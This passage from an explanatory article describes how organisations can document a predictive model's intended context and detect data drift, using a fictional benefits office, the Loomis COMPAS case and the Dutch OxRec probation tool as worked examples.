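# Detecting when a deployed model's inputs have drifted outside its intended context

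## What it means for a model to leave its intended context

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a case and returns the probability of some outcome. Hospitals use such models to estimate the risk of death in surgery, lenders the risk of default, courts the risk that someone reoffends, and welfare offices the risk that a claim contains a mistake. Developers fit the model to past cases and test it on others of the same sort. After launch, the people, forms, rules and decisions around the model keep changing. The model still returns a number for every case, even one quite unlike those in its data, so people can use it for years outside the conditions its developers had in mind without seeing any sign of trouble. Few organisations plan to look for such signs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin,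 Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after launch.

A fictional city benefits office receives 10,000 applications for housing support a month. A model estimates the probability that each application contains an error large enough to change the payment. If the estimate is 20 percent or more, a caseworker phones the applicant and corrects the form. The other applications go straight to payment. The developers fitted the model to two years of the office's applications. Caseworkers had checked every one in full and found an error in 10 percent. That rate is realistic in scale. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the payment error rate of the national food-aid programme at 10.62 percent for fiscal 2025, although that is a rate for payments, not applications.

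Statisticians call a model's inputs x and the outcome y. Here x is the facts in an application, such as household size, rent and type of employment, and y is either "error" or "no error". P(x) is the mix of applications that arrive, P(y) is the overall frequency of errors, or base rate, and P(y|x) is the probability of an error given the facts in one application. The model estimates P(y|x). The two years of checked applications are the reference data, which the office can compare with later applications.

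### The six parts of an intended context

A model's intended context is the set of conditions for which its developers built and tested it. For the benefits office it looks like this:

- who: adults who apply for housing support for their own household
- where: this city, with its rents and its application form
- when: the two years of the reference data, and the time after them for as long as the rules stay the same
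- what each input means: "income", for example, is gross monthly household income as the applicant types it in
- which outcome the model predicts: an error that changes the payment and that a full check by a caseworker would find
- which decision follows: a phone call to correct the form.

The first four parts follow an argument from medicine. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no single successful test can certify a model permanently, because populations differ between places, measurements differ between the people who take them, and both change over time. In one study of ovarian tumours across 17 centres, 26 percent of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. In another, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to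 20 percent depending on the clinician, partly because some clinicians asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted.

A change in what an input means is easy to miss because the database column keeps its name. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a software update to mammography equipment that tripled the rate at which a breast-screening system recalled women for further tests, although nobody had changed the model. Even an improvement in the data can make a model's output worse. If the benefits office starts to import income from tax records, the figures become more accurate, but the model no longer receives the suspiciously round incomes that applicants typed, which may have been one of its best clues.

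The outcome and the decision need separate entries because the recorded outcome is often a stand-in for the one that matters. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of pretrial release, where a court may care about criminal activity, which nobody can observe in full. It also notes that a decision can change the outcome. For example, once caseworkers phone high-risk applicants, some errors are corrected before anyone records them.

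### Three ways the data can shift

Suppose x records only whether an applicant is salaried or self-employed, and two-thirds of applicants in the reference data are salaried and one-third are self-employed. If there are errors in 5 percent of the salaried applicants' applications and 20 percent of the self-employed applicants', the overall error rate is 10 percent.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a delivery company moves its staff to freelance contracts, and the self-employed share of applications rises to half. Each group still makes errors at its old rate, so the model's estimates remain right for every application. But the overall error rate rises to 12.5 percent, and the caseworkers have 5,000 calls to make instead of 3,333. This is the mildest kind of shift if the new freelancers resemble the old ones, but if they don't, the model is extrapolating.

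Base-rate shift is a change in P(y). The office drops an automatic arithmetic check from its web form, mistakes of every sort become more common, and the error rate doubles to 20 percent. In the simplest version, which researchers call label shift, faulty applications look just as faulty ones did before, and correct ones look as correct ones did. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on each application:

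odds of an error given x = [P(x | error) / P(x | no error)] × [P(error) / P(no error)]

The first bracket has not changed, but the second has risen from 1/9 to 1/4, which multiplies the odds for every application by 2.25. The risk rises from 5 to about 10.6 percent for salaried applicants and from 20 to 36 percent for the self-employed.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so the same inputs now go with a different probability of the outcome. Label shift also changes that probability, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) acknowledges, but one common factor accounts for the whole change. Suppose new rules let self-employed applicants ignore small monthly swings in income and require salaried applicants to count overtime. Errors might then fall to 5 percent among the self-employed and rise to 12.5 percent among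 the salaried.

| | Self-employed share | Errors, salaried | Errors, self-employed | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 33% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Base-rate shift | 37% | 10.6% | 36% | 20% |
| Concept shift | 33% | 12.5% | 5% | 10% |

The concept shift does the most harm, because the caseworkers now phone the wrong group, and it is also the hardest to detect. The mix of applicants and the overall error rate are the same as before, so only comparing estimates with outcomes for each application or group would reveal it.

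Real changes are rarely this easy to classify. A ministerial statement in Hansard's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026) put overpayments of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, at 14.7 percent of spending in financial year 2022 and 8.5 percent in 2026. The minister credited the government's own efforts. For a model from 2022 that would be a large base-rate shift, but the totals alone are not enough to tell whether the claimants, the rules or the checks had changed. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that all three kinds of shift can reduce a model's accuracy, so a drop in accuracy does not show which kind occurred.

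### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy has two parts, and a model can lose one while keeping the other. One part is ranking, which is measured by AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC or c-statistic). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains AUC as the chance that the model correctly distinguishes a random case with the outcome from a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the office looks at five applications. Two contain errors, and the model gave them 40 and 15 percent. Three are correct, and the model gave them 20, 10 and 5 percent. This makes six pairs of one faulty and one correct application. The application at 40 percent ranks above all three correct ones, and the one at 15 percent ranks above two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about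 0.83.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the office collects 1,000 applications that the model gave a 10 percent chance of containing an error, about 100 of them should contain one. If caseworkers find errors in 200, the model may still rank applications as well as before, but its 10 percent estimate is too low.

AUC cannot detect this kind of failure because it depends only on the order of the estimates. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues note that someone could divide every probability from a cancer model by 100, so that even a woman at extremely high risk would seem to need no major surgery, without changing the AUC. The base-rate shift at the benefits office is a milder example. With employment type as the only input, and with ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.69 both before and after the shift, yet the model predicts only about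 1,060 errors a month when there are 2,000. With more inputs, an application with a true risk of about 35 percent could get an estimate of 19 percent, just under the threshold for a call, and go straight to payment. The concept shift does lower the AUC, to 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, shows this pattern in practice. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues summarise data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The model's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, but its average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. By the end, the model was predicting nearly three deaths for each one that occurred. Covariate shift alone cannot explain this. Patients did become older and sicker according to their records,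 which raised the predictions, but death became less likely for a given set of inputs, probably because surgery and anaesthesia improved.

A more recent example comes from lending. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, fitted models to loans that the American platform LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 percent. AUC did not fall in any of the three model types, but predicted and observed default rates differed by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifting every loan's log-odds by the same amount, the same operation as the factor of 2.25 above, removed 64 to 93 percent of that gap. This looks very much like a base-rate shift, but the models ranked loans only weakly to begin with (AUC of 0.61 to 0.66), and the data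 leave out loans without a final result, so some of the rise in defaults may reflect which loans from 2016 remained. The adjustment also required the true default rate for 2016, which a lender would not have had at the time.

When applicants become more alike, they are harder to rank, so AUC can fall even if the model is as accurate for each one as before. Across 104 models of heart disease, the median AUC dropped from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data, and about a third of the drop came from patients in the new data being more alike.

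### One unfamiliar case or a changed stream

An office may want to know whether a single application is out of place or whether the stream of applications as a whole has changed. Suppose an application arrives from a ship's cook who is paid in three currencies and has no fixed address. Nothing like it appears in the reference data, so it is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input and a caseworker should probably read it, but the stream as a whole hasn't changed. Now suppose the self-employed share of applicants rises from a third to a half. The office has always had self-employed applicants, so no single application is odd, but the stream has changed.

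*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) formulates these as two different statistical tests. For a single case, the detector scores how well the input suits the model and rejects the input if the score is too low. For a stream, it compares a window of recent cases with a window of reference cases and tests whether both came from the same distribution. The paper adds that single-case detection is poorly suited to finding shifts, mostly because a shift is hard to distinguish from chance in a small number of cases. Among 30 applications, the change above means 15 self-employed applicants instead of the expected 10, and chance alone often moves that count by two or three. Among 10,000, it means 5,000 instead of 3,333, and chance moves the count by about 50.

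A window test has to wait until enough inputs have arrived. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared window tests with single-image scores on aerial photographs from a source the model had not seen. Tests on windows of 16 to 64 images generally caught the change more often as the window grew. Single-image scores were available immediately but separated new from familiar images only moderately, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77. A drone may not have time to collect 64 images. A benefits office can usually wait a week for its stream test, but the ship's cook needs an answer today, so the office has reason to use both methods.

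Neither test shows that the model has become worse. Dolin and colleagues therefore separate the test for changed data from a test for lost performance, which checks whether accuracy has dropped by more than a preset margin. At the benefits office, the covariate shift would trigger the data test even though the estimates stayed correct, and no test on inputs would detect the concept shift that made the estimates wrong.

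### A new purpose for the same inputs

Suppose now that the director of the benefits office passes the scores to the fraud team, which opens an investigation into every household that scores 20 percent or more. P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) have not changed, and the model's AUC and calibration for predicting errors are as good as before. But a family that misread the form and a family that hid an income can have the same score. The threshold also no longer makes sense, because it was set for phone calls. It means accepting up to four needless calls for each error found, and a needless fraud investigation does more harm than a needless call.

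The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a change of this kind in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Northpointe designed COMPAS, a risk assessment, to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The trial judge cited Loomis's COMPAS score when he ruled out probation, although the report containing the score warned against using it to decide on prison or the severity of a sentence. The Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score but upheld those two limits. It called the tool "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, since sentencing has aims, such as retribution, that a forecast of reoffending does not address. The trial judge maintained that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, so the case documents a change of use but does not prove that the change caused harm. The court also noted that nobody had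 yet completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population, so the tool's accuracy for the people and place in this case was also unchecked.

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) imagine a clinic that trains a model to recognise psychiatric illness from patients' voices and then sells it to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its hotline. A check on inputs might flag these calls, but only because they sound different from clinic recordings. If better microphones removed that difference, the check would no longer flag the calls, but the objection to the insurer's use would remain. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a legal rule that ties a model to the purpose for which its training data was collected. Detecting a breach of purpose requires a record of the original purpose.

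The practical work therefore starts with writing down the six parts in a form that someone else can check. The organisation then tests the model on local cases before anyone relies on it, and a Dutch probation tool is the main cautionary example here. After deployment, out-of-distribution scores can flag single cases, statistical tests can compare the stream with the reference data, and recorded outcomes can show whether predictions are still accurate. Staff have to choose among these checks and decide what to do when one raises an alarm. All of this is harder for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, because nobody has stated an intended context for them and an organisation must first supply one.

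## Writing the intended context down so that it can be checked

Two templates for such a record appeared in 2018, one for data and one for models. Both quickly became popular with researchers, and *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each. Together they cover most of an intended context, but mainly in prose, which a computer cannot compare with incoming cases.

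### Datasheets and model cards

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating conditions and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for datasets. Their datasheet is a list of questions for the people who collect the data, and several of the questions bear directly on context:

- What larger set does the sample come from, and how did someone verify that it is representative?
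- Over what period did they collect the data?
- Did people report each fact themselves, or did someone observe it or infer it from other data?
- What is the label, meaning the outcome attached to each case?
- How did they clean or recode the data, and did they keep the raw version?
- For which tasks should nobody use the data?

The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. At the benefits office, the answer to the question about where each fact came from would record that applicants typed in their own incomes. A colleague who later proposed importing incomes from tax records could then see that the change affects the model. Gebru and colleagues also tested drafts with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the final version spreads them across the stages of the work.

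*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposes a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. A section on intended use lists the main uses, the main users and out-of-scope uses. A section on "factors" covers whatever might change the model's performance, such as groups of people, the instruments that capture the input, and the surroundings. The card also gives the decision threshold and the reason for it, the test data, and results for each group. Each release needs its own card. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and version 5 did much better, so a card for one version would mislead users of the other.

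| Part of the intended context | In a datasheet | In a model card |
|---|---|---|
| People | population, sampling, subgroups | groups under "factors" |
| Place | geographic coverage of the sample | surroundings, out-of-scope uses |
| Period | dates of collection, plans for updates | model date and version |
| Meaning of inputs | source of each fact, cleaning steps | instruments under "factors" |
| Outcome | label | test data and performance measures |
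| Decision | tasks to avoid | intended uses and users, threshold |

The intended-use statement adds information that nobody could reconstruct from the data. An analyst who found the benefits office's files in ten years could work out the applicants' ages and application dates, but not that a score of 20 percent was supposed to lead to a phone call.

Some use statements are easier to check than others. One of the sample restrictions from Mitchell and colleagues is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". A program can check this by counting the tokens, which are the pieces of words that a language model processes. The card for the toxicity classifier also rules out judging specific individuals, but nothing in a comment shows whether a moderator is using its score to judge the person who wrote it.

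OxRec is a questionnaire that Dutch probation workers use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed in December 2025, includes details that software could check: only probation workers use the tool, it has 13 multiple-choice questions, and an estimate of 50 percent or more for any reoffending within two years counts as high. The entry also says that there is always meaningful human intervention and that the tool supports professional judgement without replacing it, but it gives no measure for either claim.

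### How developers fill in the documents

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, made the first large count of model cards, using Hugging Face, a public library of models. In October 2022, 32,111 of its 74,970 models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3 percent had a section on training, but only 17.4 percent had one on limitations, and that share was falling. Limitations sections were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, at 39 percent. Only 8.1 percent of the sections on uses mentioned misapplications.

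Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found cards for 993 of the 1,000 most popular models on the same site, but only 231 of the 926 cards in English contained 1,000 words of description. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed 100 cards. Over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, and roughly 60 percent covered out-of-scope uses. The cards often mentioned limitations but seldom discussed them in any depth. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found some text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

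Documentation looks worse outside the most popular models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, in which 14 percent disclosed their training datasets and 18 percent reported information on bias. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that information on limitations and responsible use was thin or missing. Their program, which converts each model's documentation into standard fields, may have missed limitations that a developer mentioned in passing. An office that wanted to read context automatically from other people's cards would have the same problem, because usage information appears under many different headings (Mamirov and colleagues found 97).

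Time is probably not the whole explanation. For an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee with a research background wrote detailed cards for 42 models, averaging 40 minutes each. Language models can now write a first draft, and when Toma and colleagues generated cards for 48 models this way, 54 percent were entirely correct. The drafts differed most from the human originals in sections that depend on interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automating datasheets because thinking through the answers is much of the benefit. A language model could copy a form's version number into a card, but it can't determine what the director of a benefits office will let the fraud team do.

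These figures all come from one public library, where developers write for strangers. An organisation that documents a model for its own staff has better information and more reason to use it, but its documentation can still have gaps. For example, the impact assessment field in OxRec's register entry is empty, although the text further down records that an assessment took place.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

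In the European Union, a use statement also has legal meaning. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the AI Act's definitions, defines an intended purpose as the use that the provider has in mind for a system. That includes the setting and conditions that the provider describes in its instructions, its advertising and sales statements, and its technical documentation. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer, so a benefits office that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

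A sales brochure can extend a system's intended purpose as much as a manual can, so the sales team needs to know what the developers tested. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an accuracy figure has little legal meaning until somebody has written that purpose down.

"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The fraud team's interest in the benefits office's scores, for example, is foreseeable because the two teams work for the same employer, the scores are already in the database, and a high score looks like a lead. The office could therefore list the fraud team's use of the scores as misuse before launch and block the team's accounts from opening them.

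The Act's definitions do not require a provider to describe the context in measurable terms, though the Act has separate duties on monitoring after launch. An intended purpose could include the phrase "for use with typical applicants", and nobody could tell from it when the applicants had stopped being typical.

### From a vague statement to eight conditions

Suppose the benefits office's first draft reads: "The model helps staff find housing-support applications that contain mistakes. It is suitable for typical applicants and should inform a caseworker's judgement, not replace it."

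To turn "typical applicants" into a test, the office first asks the developers what they meant by it. They meant adults who apply for their own household, in roughly the same mix as the reference data. The office then looks for data fields that would change if this stopped being true. The form records age and household. The mix is harder to check, but the share of self-employed applicants is a reasonable start, because the error rate for them in the reference data was four times the rate for salaried applicants.

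The allowed range for the self-employed share is better based on when a change would cause trouble than on chance variation. With 10,000 applications a month, chance alone moves the share by only about half a percentage point, so a range that allowed only for chance would raise an alarm whenever a harvest or a busy holiday season moved it by two points. If employment type is the model's only input, every self-employed applicant gets a call, so each additional percentage point means 100 more calls a month. If the caseworkers can make 4,000 calls a month, the upper limit is 40 percent. For the lower limit, the office might use the lowest monthly share in the reference data, say 28 percent.

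Finally, the office names a person who can stop the scores and sets a date after which the condition counts as broken unless that person renews it. For a model that starts work in January 2027, the result might look like this:

| Condition | Data field | Allowed range | Responsible | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant is an adult applying for their own household | age; household | 18 or over; "own" | intake manager | 31 December 2027 |
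| The home is in this city | postcode | the city's postcodes | intake manager | 31 December 2027 |
| The benefit rules are the same as in the reference data | rulebook version | version 12 | policy officer | next rule change, or 30 June 2027 |
| Income is gross monthly household income as the applicant typed it | form version; source of income figure | form 4; "applicant" | forms manager | next new form, or 30 June 2027 |
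| The mix of applicants resembles the reference data | employment type, by month | 28 to 40 percent self-employed | data analyst | 30 June 2027 |
| An "error" changes the payment and comes from a full check | type of check; payment before and after | "full"; any difference | quality manager | 31 December 2027 |
| A score of 20 percent or more leads to a phone call and nothing else | **no field can test this**; the access log shows who opened a score | caseworkers only | director | 31 March 2027 |
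| The caseworker judges the form and does not treat the score as evidence | **no field can test this** | none; a reviewer reads 50 case files | outside reviewer | 31 March 2027 |

The office can test the first five conditions on the reference data before launch. Nearly every old application should pass. If one in ten fails, the developers have probably misunderstood a field or set a range too narrowly.

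The condition about errors can't be checked under the current plan. The reference data came from full checks, but after launch caseworkers will only phone the applicants with high scores, so from the first month the database would contain no full checks. To learn whether the predictions are still right, the office has to decide before launch to keep checking some applications in full.

The last two conditions expire after three months because only people can check them. An access log would show a fraud investigator opening a score, but not a caseworker emailing the investigator a list of names. The log is still worth having, as long as nobody treats it as a test of the decision itself.

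Each condition in the table also covers only one or two fields. The ship's cook with no fixed address would fail the postcode condition, but a cook with a local address and wages in three currencies would pass every condition. Finding unusual combinations requires the out-of-distribution scores, which compare a whole case with the reference data.

### A use statement under strain: *State v. Loomis*

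COMPAS, Northpointe's risk assessment for corrections departments, reached American courtrooms gradually. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, only probation and parole departments used such tools at first. In 2007 a national conference of chief justices passed a resolution supporting sentencing practices that reduce reoffending. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. By the time a judge sentenced Eric Loomis, the COMPAS results were attached to the presentence report, which a judge reads before passing sentence. A state appeals court approved their use at sentencing in 2015.

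Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and COMPAS rated his risk as high on all three of its scales. The prosecutor urged the judge to consider these ratings. Despite the report's warning, the judge did so when he ruled out probation, but he also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision.

The Supreme Court's main remedy was more text. Every presentence report with COMPAS results must now repeat the limits on using scores to decide on prison or severity, and add that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The report must also tell judges that:

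- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how COMPAS weighs each factor
- the scores come from group data and can identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies question whether the scores rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change
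- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to update these warnings as evidence came in, for example by removing the validation warning after a Wisconsin study. This is similar to an expiry date, but the court set no date and named nobody to make the updates.

The court had good reasons not to ban the scores. Without them, judges and corrections officers often rely on intuition, which nobody can inspect. A low score can help a defendant avoid prison, and scores can inform decisions about drug tests or how often someone must check in. Loomis had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record that he could check for mistakes. The court also required judges to explain which other factors independently support a sentence, so that a higher court has some reasoning to review.

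A warning can correct a judge who believes that COMPAS measures how much punishment someone deserves. It also gives a defence lawyer a standard to point to, which is how the change of use in this case came to light. But it cannot show how much weight a judge gives to a score. The Supreme Court concluded that the trial judge had given this one "little or no weight", based partly on his later statement that the sentence would have been the same without it. He may well have been right, but nobody can repeat the sentencing to find out. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider a COMPAS score but not rely on it, yet the same words in a transcript could describe either. ProPublica's article on the ruling, which Urban Milwaukee ran as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, expressed doubt that judges could follow such instructions in practice.

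Some evidence suggests a wider problem with written guidance. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that some American jurisdictions use risk tools in ways that contradict the tools' own guidelines. It also cites a study in which "high risk" meant a predicted chance of rearrest from 10 to 42 percent, depending on the tool. Readers who don't know what chance a "high" score represents will find it hard to follow a warning not to overrate it.

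Some promises about judgement can be checked with rough measurements. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections told its staff to expect to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10 percent of cases. Managers can count these disagreements in a database. If staff overrode only one score in a thousand, managers would have reason to suspect that staff had stopped judging for themselves, although a rate of 10 percent would not prove that they were judging well. For sentencing, a state could leave the risk scores out of a random selection of presentence reports and compare the sentences. This would measure how much the scores affect sentences across many cases, though not in any single one.

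Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, announced the ruling in its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, with a headline about the court affirming the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The announcement also quoted the court's condition that judges observe the limitations. Under the EU's definition, promotional statements count towards a system's intended purpose, so an announcement like this could help make sentencing part of COMPAS's intended purpose, even though Northpointe had not designed the tool for sentencing.

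### Documents as a reference for later checks

One objection is that none of this paperwork detects anything. Loomis's presentence report contained a clear warning, and the judge cited the score anyway. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. A carefully completed form may even reassure managers who would otherwise have looked at the cases.

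Documents describing the intended context are useful only if someone compares the deployed model with them, and every later check depends on such a comparison. A score for unfamiliar cases needs a set of familiar ones, a test on the input stream needs a reference period, and an error count needs a definition of an error and a way to find errors. If analysts choose these only after a problem appears, they can, knowingly or not, choose ones that hide it.

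The conditions can also catch changes that statistics would miss. When the benefits office's new rules cut the error rate among self-employed applicants from 20 to 5 percent and raised it among salaried applicants from 5 to 12.5 percent, the mix of applicants and the overall rate of 10 percent stayed the same. No test on the inputs would have detected the change, but the rulebook version did change. A policy officer responsible for that condition could have stopped the scores on the day the rules took effect, months before enough outcomes had come in to reveal the damage. Similarly, the form version would have changed when the office dropped the arithmetic check from its web form.

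Checking applications against the written conditions reveals a change only if it shows up in a listed field. If self-employed applicants started using better accounting software, they would make fewer errors, but the rulebook and the form would stay the same. The office would have to find out about the change from outcomes. The listed ranges also describe only the applications the developers had, so an application can meet every condition and still get a poor prediction if the model was never accurate for people like that applicant.

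## Testing whether a model fits before it is relied on

A record of the intended context describes the cases for which developers built a model. An organisation that wants to use the model has to find out whether its own cases match that description and whether the predictions come true for them. It can do so in five steps:

1. compare the local population with the people in the developers' data
2. compare the definition of each input
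3. test ranking and calibration on local cases with known outcomes
4. check that the installed software gives the same answers as the published formula
5. run a pilot.

Doing the steps in this order saves money because the first two need only documents and summary tables, and a bad result in either may rule the model out before anyone has spent time collecting outcomes.

The Dutch probation service took some of these steps but skipped others before it adopted OxRec, its questionnaire for estimating the risk of reoffending, in 2018. The software then miscalculated for seven years without anyone noticing. The national Inspectorate of Justice and Security revealed the faults in its February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. By then probation workers were using OxRec more than 43,500 times a year and including its result in every report advising a prosecutor or judge about someone's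 risk.

### Comparing the people

Researchers at the University of Oxford fitted OxRec to data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service uses it for prisoners, but also for convicted people who are not sent to prison and for suspects awaiting trial. By 2025 the Swedish data were 16 to 24 years old.

To compare two populations, an analyst checks how common each characteristic is in both, and then how common the outcome is. The probation service could do this because it had asked OxRec's developers to test the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. Among the Dutch prisoners, 30 percent used drugs, compared with 23 percent in Sweden, and 67 percent had an earlier conviction for violence, compared with 53 percent. Both characteristics raise OxRec's risk estimate. Yet 44 percent of the Dutch prisoners reoffended within two years, compared with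 59 percent of the Swedish ones.

A covariate shift alone is unlikely to produce this pattern, since a riskier mix of people should reoffend more. The relation between the inputs and the outcome probably also differs between the countries, perhaps partly because "reoffending" in these data means a new conviction, which depends on the police and courts as well as the person.

Suspects fit the Swedish data worst. Everyone in a prison sample has a conviction, but some suspects are innocent. Adjusting the formula can't fix this, because "reoffend" has no clear meaning for an innocent person with no record.

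### Comparing the questions

OxRec adds up a weight for each answer and converts the total into a probability. In the version for violent reoffending, for example, being a woman lowers the total by 1.364 and misusing drugs raises it by 0.4117. Each weight comes from the Swedish data, so it applies to the question as the Swedish researchers defined it.

The Inspectorate found that the Dutch definitions differed for eleven of the thirteen inputs. In the original Swedish data, someone had a job if they earned money from at least four hours of work a month. The Dutch software also counts volunteering and looking after children, so it treats a full-time parent without paid work as employed and gives them a weight that the developers had estimated from people with wages. Caring for children may well reduce reoffending as much as paid work does, but nobody had checked.

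This comparison takes an afternoon with two questionnaires and a table. The developers published such a table in 2019, so the probation service could have looked up every difference. It could then have asked the questions in the original way or had the weights re-estimated for the Dutch definitions.

The Dutch version has no question for two of the original fifteen inputs. One is migration background, which the probation service left out to avoid treating people differently by ethnicity. The software gives everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migrant, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. The other is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data contained no information about it, so the software scores every client as having none. A probation worker who knows that a client is psychotic cannot enter this, so OxRec underestimates that client's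 risk.

### Testing predictions on local cases

To test a model locally, the organisation runs it on past cases that are old enough to have an outcome and compares the predictions with what happened. OxRec predicts reoffending within one and two years, so the cases must be at least two years old.

The developers' Dutch test gave an AUC of 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The Inspectorate rates the Dutch result as "limited" and the Swedish one as "reasonable". Part of the drop may come from the changed definitions, as the developers acknowledged. The tool also greatly overestimated how many Dutch people would reoffend.

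An organisation can respond to poor calibration by recalibrating the model or retraining it. Recalibration keeps the model's weights in proportion to each other and changes only one or two numbers that apply to everyone, usually to raise or lower all the estimates together. Retraining re-estimates every weight from local cases. OxRec's developers recalibrated the model, and its average predictions then matched the Dutch reoffending rates.

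Recalibration needs fewer cases and is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in a small sample, but it can make some estimates worse. Suppose the benefits office had bought its model from a larger city instead of building one. The purchased model gives salaried applicants a 15 percent chance of an error and self-employed applicants 20 percent. Since two-thirds of applicants are salaried, it predicts errors in 16.7 percent of applications, but caseworkers find them in 10 percent. The office multiplies every estimate by 0.6 and the average is now exactly right:

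| | Purchased model | After recalibration | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 15% | 9% | 5% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| All applications | 16.7% | 10% | 10% |

The estimate for the self-employed was correct and is now far too low. It has also dropped below the 20 percent threshold, so nobody phones them. The ranking of applicants has not changed. Bringing the estimates to 5 and 20 percent would require retraining, or at least an adjustment that treats the two groups differently.

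The same limits apply to OxRec. Its average predicted risk came from the Dutch cases of 2011 and 2012, but the relative importance of drugs, age and having a job still came from Swedish prisoners. Recalibration also hides the effect of a missing input. If 3 in 100 people have a severe mental illness, underestimating their risk barely changes the average for all 100, so the tool can look well calibrated overall while being wrong for those three. The Inspectorate argues that fixing an input at one value is acceptable for assessing a whole population but unsuitable for predictions about individuals.

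In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Seena Fazel, one of the developers, rejected the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, saying the team had revised the model for the Dutch population and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. The team did adjust the overall level of risk, but the Inspectorate's objection concerns the weights. The developers could have estimated new weights from their more than 15,000 Dutch cases, and the probation service has collected far more data since.

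Retraining OxRec without migration background could have let correlated inputs, such as neighbourhood and income, take over part of that variable's effect, because a model estimates all its weights together. The retrained model might have predicted better but discriminated more by migration background, and the service would have had to test for both.

### Tools without a complete local test

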